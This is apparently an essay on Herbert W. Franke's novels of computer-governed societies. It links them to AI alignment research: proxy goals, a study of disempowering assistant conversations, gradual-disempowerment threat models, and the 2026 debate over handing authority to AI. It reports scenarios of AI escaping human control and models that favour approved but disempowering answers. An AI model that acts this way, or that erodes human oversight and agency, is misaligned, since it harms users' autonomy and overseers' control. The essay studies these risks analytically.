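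The state measures how far each person departs from the prescribed line, corrects departures by demotion or "reprogramming", and keeps the whole class order steady. It has taken precautions against the fourth question, who chose the goal. BookBeat's *YPSILON MINUS* says that Erman comes across the events that led to the computer-run state, which were deleted from the historical records long ago. Citizens who have never heard of these events can easily take the system for a fact of nature, and they are unlikely to oppose a decision if they don't know that anyone made it.

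The checking procedure leads to the revolt. The state had removed the three years from Erman's file and evidently from his memory as well, which was safe as long as nobody compared the two. Now the computer has ordered Erman to examine the file, and only he can see that his memory has the same gap. Another clerk might have noticed the gap in the file but would have learned nothing by asking Erman about it.

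The order also gives him a motive, because he could lose his place in the city if his file stays incomplete. Even a frightened, loyal citizen would want to fill the gap. He has to use forbidden channels to do it, and there he learns that he once organised a resistance group against the government and that the state caught and reprogrammed its leaders. By now he has stopped being an obedient clerk and become a rebel for the second time.

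Erman needs lost documents that describe the entire structure of the computer system. With them, someone could dismantle the state's control over its citizens. Erman was a skilled programmer, and he gradually recovers his ability as he searches. The state has made this possible by giving him, a former resistance organiser, a job in its computer centre. It may have had little choice, since a government that depends on computers needs people who can work with them, and Erman would have been useless if his treatment had removed all his skill.

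The publisher's text on BookBeat leaves open whether the order was a machine's error or a clever move by a hidden, inhuman intelligence. If it was an error, the computer lacked a rule that most human offices would have against sending clerks their own files. If it was deliberate, it may have been a test of whether the reprogramming had held, like the invented escapes in *The Mind Net*. Such a test would have been reckless, because it gave the suspect the evidence he needed.

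The story includes official texts and decrees that set out how the authorities manipulate the population, prevent uprisings and correct disobedience. Campoamor Stursberg considers them one of the most interesting parts of the book. In his memorial essay in Wylutzki and Kettlitz, Esselborn explains that Franke often uses invented documents, sometimes in a different typeface, to set opposing perspectives against each other. Here Erman knows only what has happened to him, while the reader also sees the rules behind it. The decrees make the officials more culpable than the regulator in Lem's electrocracy because they show that the officials have a written plan, whereas the regulator does harm without having planned it.

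The lost documents are a convenient plot device, since it is hard to believe that one set of papers could describe all of a state's computers, or that having them would be enough to change the state. Campoamor Stursberg also finds the computer technology plainly out of date. Still, Erman has a better idea than the rebels in *The Ivory Tower*, who tried to destroy a machine that billions of people relied on. Someone who understood the city's system might be able to remove the surveillance and keep the food supply running.

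### *Sphinx_2* and *Escape to Mars*

By *Sphinx_2* (2004), comfort has become a privilege. Much of the world is uninhabitable. Schweitzer Online's *SPHINX_2* describes rich city-states whose people live under protective domes, while the less privileged belong to an Alliance of Free Nations. As in *Zone Null*, the side with "free" in its name is the less comfortable one. Under the domes, tissue cultures and automated breeding provide the food, and people pass the time with virtual walks, "emotion boxes" and "parasex".

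Gareth, a young scientist, receives a visit from the "Society for Gentle Suicide". He panics when someone leads him to believe he has lung cancer, and it takes him a long time to find out what these people really want with him. Nobody has to threaten him, because a man who believes he is dying may accept help he would otherwise refuse, and he has to trust others for the diagnosis. The offer is harder to resist than an arrest because it is kind and there is no obvious enemy.

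The publisher presents *Sphinx_2* as a warning about genetic research, cloning and unscrupulous science. Esselborn, who puts artificial intelligence first, describes it as the story of an AI that becomes overpowering. He counts it among Franke's anticipations of the "singularity", the point at which such a system develops on its own beyond human control. That would be a change from Omnivac, where a group of people asked the questions and could, in principle, have asked different ones. An AI that sets its own course does not depend on people asking it things, so the answer to the fourth question would be that the machine chose the goal, an answer that none of the earlier computer novels gives.

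In *Escape to Mars* (*Flucht zum Mars*, 2007), an AI called Barbie Brain runs a centralised society in the 23rd century. Campoamor Stursberg calls it dictatorial, while Esselborn lists the novel under caring paternalism, as an alternative to dictatorship. Both labels can fit, since dictatorship concerns who decides and paternalism concerns how people are treated.

The society sends eight astronauts to Mars to find an old Chinese base that supposedly hides relics of the last imperial dynasty. Cameras broadcast the whole expedition live as a television show. The authorities have marked nearly all the crew as not entirely reliable because they criticise the system. The show turns these critics and their dissent into entertainment, which would be cheaper and more popular than imprisoning them for a government that wants calm.

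Franke gives a different reason for the choice of crew. Their leader, Ramses, reveals that an asteroid is about to destroy Earth and that the real purpose of the journey is to save the crew. But the asteroid breaks up and does little damage. The treasure is a store of palladium guarded by androids, and Ramses wants it so badly that he murders three of the others and tries to escape with an accomplice. The androids kill him, but he has already started the ship's launch sequence, and the four survivors must race to board it before it leaves.

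Barbie Brain commits none of these murders. As in *The Ivory Tower*, people from a computer-run Earth start killing one another once they get away from it. That is a poor argument for such computers, because Ramses kills for palladium, and his greed is little evidence of whether the others could have governed themselves.

### Escape and resistance

The endings of these novels only partly support Esselborn's view that Franke moved from writing about escape in the 1960s to writing about resistance in the 1970s and 1980s. Esselborn attributes the change to the political situation, which allowed Franke to imagine that resistance might work.

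Several novels support his view. In *The Steel Desert* (*Die Stahlwüste*, 1962), two totalitarian blocs, one American and one European, are preparing another war. A European agent discovers that the authorities are manipulating reality to keep the confrontation going. A secret faction on both continents is working for change, but he can find freedom only among exiles on the Moon. The rebels in *The Ivory Tower* have to go even further. Among the later books, Esselborn considers *Ypsilon Minus* the most impressive example of a rebel whose disturbance can change a rigid order. Campoamor Stursberg adds *School for Supermen* (1980) and *The Coldness of Space* (1984), whose heroes free themselves from a rigged reality and begin to fight a digital opponent.

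Other novels don't fit. In *The Glass Trap* (1962), the colony already breaks out of its dictatorship, and *Zone Null*, at the start of the supposedly more hopeful decade, ends with a fugitive. In *Sirius Transit* (1979), Barry Griffin investigates his brother's company, which sells passages to an unspoilt planet, and gets lost for good in a system of perfect illusions. *Death of an Immortal* (1982) is one of Esselborn's own examples of resistance, but its hero, the neurologist Arvid, learns from an underground group that nobody can leave their colony for Earth, and Franke only hints that things may change later. Esselborn's other example, *The Centre of the Milky Way*, came out in 1990.

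The difference between the decades is therefore a tendency at most. Characters in the 1960s novels also resist, some of them with determination. Abersen sets out to murder his commander, and Mortimer gives up his body. But they have no way to win. Erman's better chances may owe something to the political mood of the 1970s, but the plot explains them well enough, since he works inside the system and knows how to program it.

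Any hope in Franke's earlier novels did not last to the end of his career. In *Escape to Mars*, the survivors flee from androids instead of fighting Barbie Brain. Franke may never have meant his books to form a programme of liberation. In a 2022 interview with Dominik Irtenkauf for the magazine Telepolis, he said that he had never intended to change the world and had only wanted to hint at problems.

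## Franke's theme and present worries about AI alignment

Most people who have linked Franke's fiction to artificial intelligence have an interest in his reputation. Springer's 2024 edition of *The Orchid Cage* has, besides Esselborn's epilogue, a foreword by the German science fiction writer Dietmar Dath, who credits the book with "the urgency of prophetic horror". The foundation devoted to Franke's work, art meets science (Foundation Herbert W. Franke), comments that people today would call the Machine an artificial intelligence. Its programme note, *Multimedia Theater Play Based on a Classic Sci Fi Novel*, describes a "moral and all-encompassing happiness machine" that grants every wish and so leads people into an evolutionary horror.

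There is less independent support. SF Encyclopedia counts Franke among the first contemporary German science fiction writers to rank with those in English, but that assessment concerns his fiction rather than his ideas about AI. The description of him as one of the world's first theorists of artificial intelligence comes from the publisher's blurb for his *Kunst und Konstruktion* (2026), which his widow, Susanne Päch, edited. Esselborn's essay on AI novels in *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2024* (2024) lists consciousness, reprogramming and world domination in its subtitle. World domination is the usual fear in such novels, but *The Orchid Cage* describes a different danger, since the Machine runs its planet by serving the people who built it.

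AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. The comparison with Franke below is a reader's interpretation and is not based on any alignment researcher's use of his novels.

### Locks and reasons

Franke once proposed a way to control an artificial being. In about 1970 he wrote an article on the "Kyborg", part human and part machine, for a book in which scientists discussed Erich von Däniken's theory that the gods were astronauts. Päch retells it in *Herbert W. Franke's Space Cyborg* (Foundation Herbert W. Franke). Franke wrote that such a being needs an ethical program, which in cybernetic terms means that "locks are built in for certain types of behaviour".

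Unlike feedback, which corrects results, a lock rules out an action in advance. Locks suit acts that are always wrong and easy to recognise, such as murder. A lock against murder would have done little for the people in *The Orchid Cage*, whose machines never attacked them. A lock against letting anyone come to harm would have given those machines another reason to keep people indoors. Franke also saw that another civilisation might build such machines without ethical concerns like ours, so locks protect people only from machines whose builders chose to install them.

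Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, now relies less on rules. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) presents a training document that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic argues that a model must understand the reasons to cope with situations nobody foresaw. The company kept firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases, such as helping with a biological attack, and these rules come closest to Franke's locks. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

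A model that understands the reasons behind its rules could recognize a slow decline that no list of forbidden acts would catch. But it may still weigh those reasons badly, and outsiders can check whether it follows a firm rule more easily than whether it judges well. Human oversight is meant to catch such errors, but it works only as long as people want to intervene. In *The Orchid Cage*, nobody would have asked the machines to stop, even if they had been ready to do so at any request.

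### Felt happiness as a proxy goal

A proxy goal is a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a system can achieve it while missing the real aim. For someone who works, eats and has friends, feeling content is fair evidence that life is going well. It stops being evidence once a machine produces the feeling directly, because the person would feel content however badly life was going. The machines in *The Orchid Cage* kept people content but let them lose everything else, including thought.

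Companies that make AI assistants face a milder version of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train a language model on large amounts of text and then adjust it, partly with people's ratings of its answers. Often a second model learns to predict these ratings and supplies the reward used in training. But a rating shows only that someone liked an answer at the time, not whether it did them any good.

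Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would still have 76,000 such cases a day. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

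Users often sought this kind of help. They asked Claude to decide who was right in a quarrel, or to write messages to a partner, which they apparently sent unchanged. Some immediately regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Yet in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received more approval than average. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes chose the more disempowering answer. Training on approval could therefore reward an assistant for making decisions that users would do better to make themselves.

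The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and the researchers could seldom tell what happened after a conversation ended. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have a strong desire to defer, in which case the ratings would measure what users really want. The same doubt applies to *The Orchid Cage*. If the ancestors really wanted only pleasant feelings, their machines were pursuing that goal and not a proxy for it, and the mistake was in what the ancestors wanted.

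### Losing control without an enemy

Some researchers worry about the same loss of control across a whole society. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as institutions come to rely on AI instead of them, without any hostile takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why institutions serve people. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that companies and states need people's work, taxes and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

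AI could end people's influence over companies and governments. A company that insists on human checks will be slower than one that lets AI decide, and will lose business to it. Wages and other labour income, now about 60 per cent of American GDP, would shrink, leaving people with less influence as customers. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as states that live on oil revenue do now. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, which limits what a government can do to its people, but the government could replace them with machines.

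The obvious remedies may only move the problem. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, they depend on the state without it needing them. If people turn to the law for protection, companies can spend their new profits on changing the law and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people remain prosperous, crime falls, and government looks "highly efficient and even benevolent". Citizens still vote, but AI systems draft, interpret and carry out the laws, and even politicians lose touch with the important decisions. In the harsher one, AI outbids humans for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs, although drugs and virtual worlds may be plentiful.

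Franke's fiction also has drugs and virtual worlds, but the cause is different. In his societies, a central computer or a ruler usually tries to look after people or keep them in order. Kulveit and colleagues imagine many systems that each do what they were asked, while competition drives the whole away from human interests. This could happen without anyone choosing it, and nothing would oblige these systems to keep feeding people who were no longer useful to them. *The Orchid Cage* is more hopeful in this respect, because its machines never stop caring for people.

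*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. The inhabitants of *The Orchid Cage* have lost both, but the citizens in *Ypsilon Minus* have not, since Erman recovers the skill he needs to fight the system.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, objects that people would still own the machines. If nobody earns wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and states can tax AI systems' earnings. Most people might lose their influence, but a few would become very powerful. Davidson doubts that the leaders of the main states and AI companies would compete until they too lost control, because truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach agreements. If alignment is solved, he guesses, the disempowerment of everyone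 is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. *Ypsilon Minus*, where a ruling class keeps its privileges, would then be a better warning than *The Orchid Cage*.

Davidson also expects people to deal with the problem as it emerges, since it would develop slowly and everyone would have strong reasons to act. This argument is more convincing for the harsher outcome, where hunger would alert people to the problem, than for the milder one, where prosperous people may see no reason to give up a system that serves them well.

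Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, uses cybernetic terms to object to these scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that they include only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to more, and leave out negative feedback, in which people notice the change, organise and push back. He borrows an image in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

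There is already some resistance. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. People notice higher bills, and benevolent domination would remove such grievances. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest while AI still causes visible problems.

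### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People might also give up control on purpose. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thinks people in the industry hold this view because the outcome seems inevitable, not because they think it good, and he urged his audience to reject it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at an AI lab who expects rule by a "(hopefully benevolent) AI God". He did not prefer this outcome, which Franke wrote as a horror story, but thought it much better than everyone dying.

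The argument became public on 25 November. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, people would be foolish, and perhaps wrong, to keep control. They point to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive less if the statistics show that the cars are safer.

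Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. Rival executives took a firmer line in public. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should have agency over the future and, as Castro reports, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

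Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". As Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he opposes letting AI govern but thinks that letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report, and Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

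These executives run competing companies, and Castro suggests that they may disagree less in practice than in their rhetoric. It is harder to say where a task ends and government begins. The passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and almost everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. Omnivac, the computer in *The Ivory Tower*, decides whether a cure is worth the crowding it would cause. Finding the cure is a task, but weighing the interests of the sick against everyone else's is government, even though lives depend on it. Statistics can't settle that question, because people disagree about which result would be better.

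A society could also hand its government over to a machine one task at a time. Without ever deciding to be ruled by it, the society might end up like the world Mortimer's group wants to liberate, where billions of people can no longer do without such a machine.

### Where the comparison fails

The governing computers in Franke's fiction mostly run programs that somebody wrote. The novelists Judith and Christian Vogt explain in *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2024* that the programmer of such software made the decision long ago and the machine only applies it. Developers instead train today's AI models, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls "grown more than designed", according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (2026).

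The builders of the city in *The Orchid Cage* got what they asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing. Companies that train AI models also cannot be sure that a model has learned what they asked for, a problem that hardly arises in the novel. Franke came closer to this problem in *Sphinx_2*, whose AI develops beyond human control.

The caring machines also keep people alive, so Franke's fiction offers little insight into the fear of extinction. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

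Esselborn's claim that automatic systems lack foresight and imagination no longer holds for AI. Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026) describes how AI systems have found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, and how engineers are hurrying to strengthen software before attackers can use such discoveries. Finding these flaws is a kind of foresight, since it anticipates attacks that have not happened yet.

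AI has also produced new mathematics, which a system that could only repeat what had already worked would not have done. Mills mentions a breakthrough by Anthropic on a "Holy Grail" problem, and writes that advances in mathematics and reasoning have persuaded people in the industry that superintelligence is close.

None of this refutes Franke's broader belief, reported by art meets science, that real chance makes the future fundamentally unpredictable. Chance limits people as much as machines. But these advances weaken the link between rule by machines and static order, because an inventive AI could keep a society changing while its people only watched. Franke's remedy for a static society was creative innovation, which would not help these people if the machines did all the innovating.

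### Fiction as evidence

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, objected to arguing from stories at all. He complained that people who hear about advanced AI immediately think of films such as *The Terminator*. An author decides what happens in a story, so its events are not observations of the real world. A plot also needs many specific details, and each one makes the story more vivid but less probable. People who start from a film tend to adjust its picture of the future when they should be thinking afresh.

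This means that Franke's story of machines turning people into orchids is not evidence that they will. Nor do the drugs and virtual worlds in *Gradual Disempowerment* confirm his novels, or his novels confirm the paper.

According to art meets science, Franke never saw himself as a prophet and wanted to give readers possible models of the future to think about. The Vogts likewise write that science fiction is not meant to predict the future.

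A novel can still help readers work out what they value, because the answer does not depend on how likely the story is to happen. Foundation Herbert W. Franke's *Franke's "The Orchid Cage" a spectacular theater performance* describes machines that give people eternal life, security and happiness. Readers who think these people have still lost something cannot also believe that feeling happy is all that matters.

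The test is imperfect, though, because Franke also gave the inhabitants plant-like bodies, and some readers may be reacting to those more than to the loss of thought. An author's control over the details can distort a value judgment as easily as a forecast. One way to check is to compare the orchids with the people in *Zone Null*, who keep their minds and interests but also let machines run their society. Anyone who pities the orchids but envies the people in the zone must be objecting to something other than dependence on machines.
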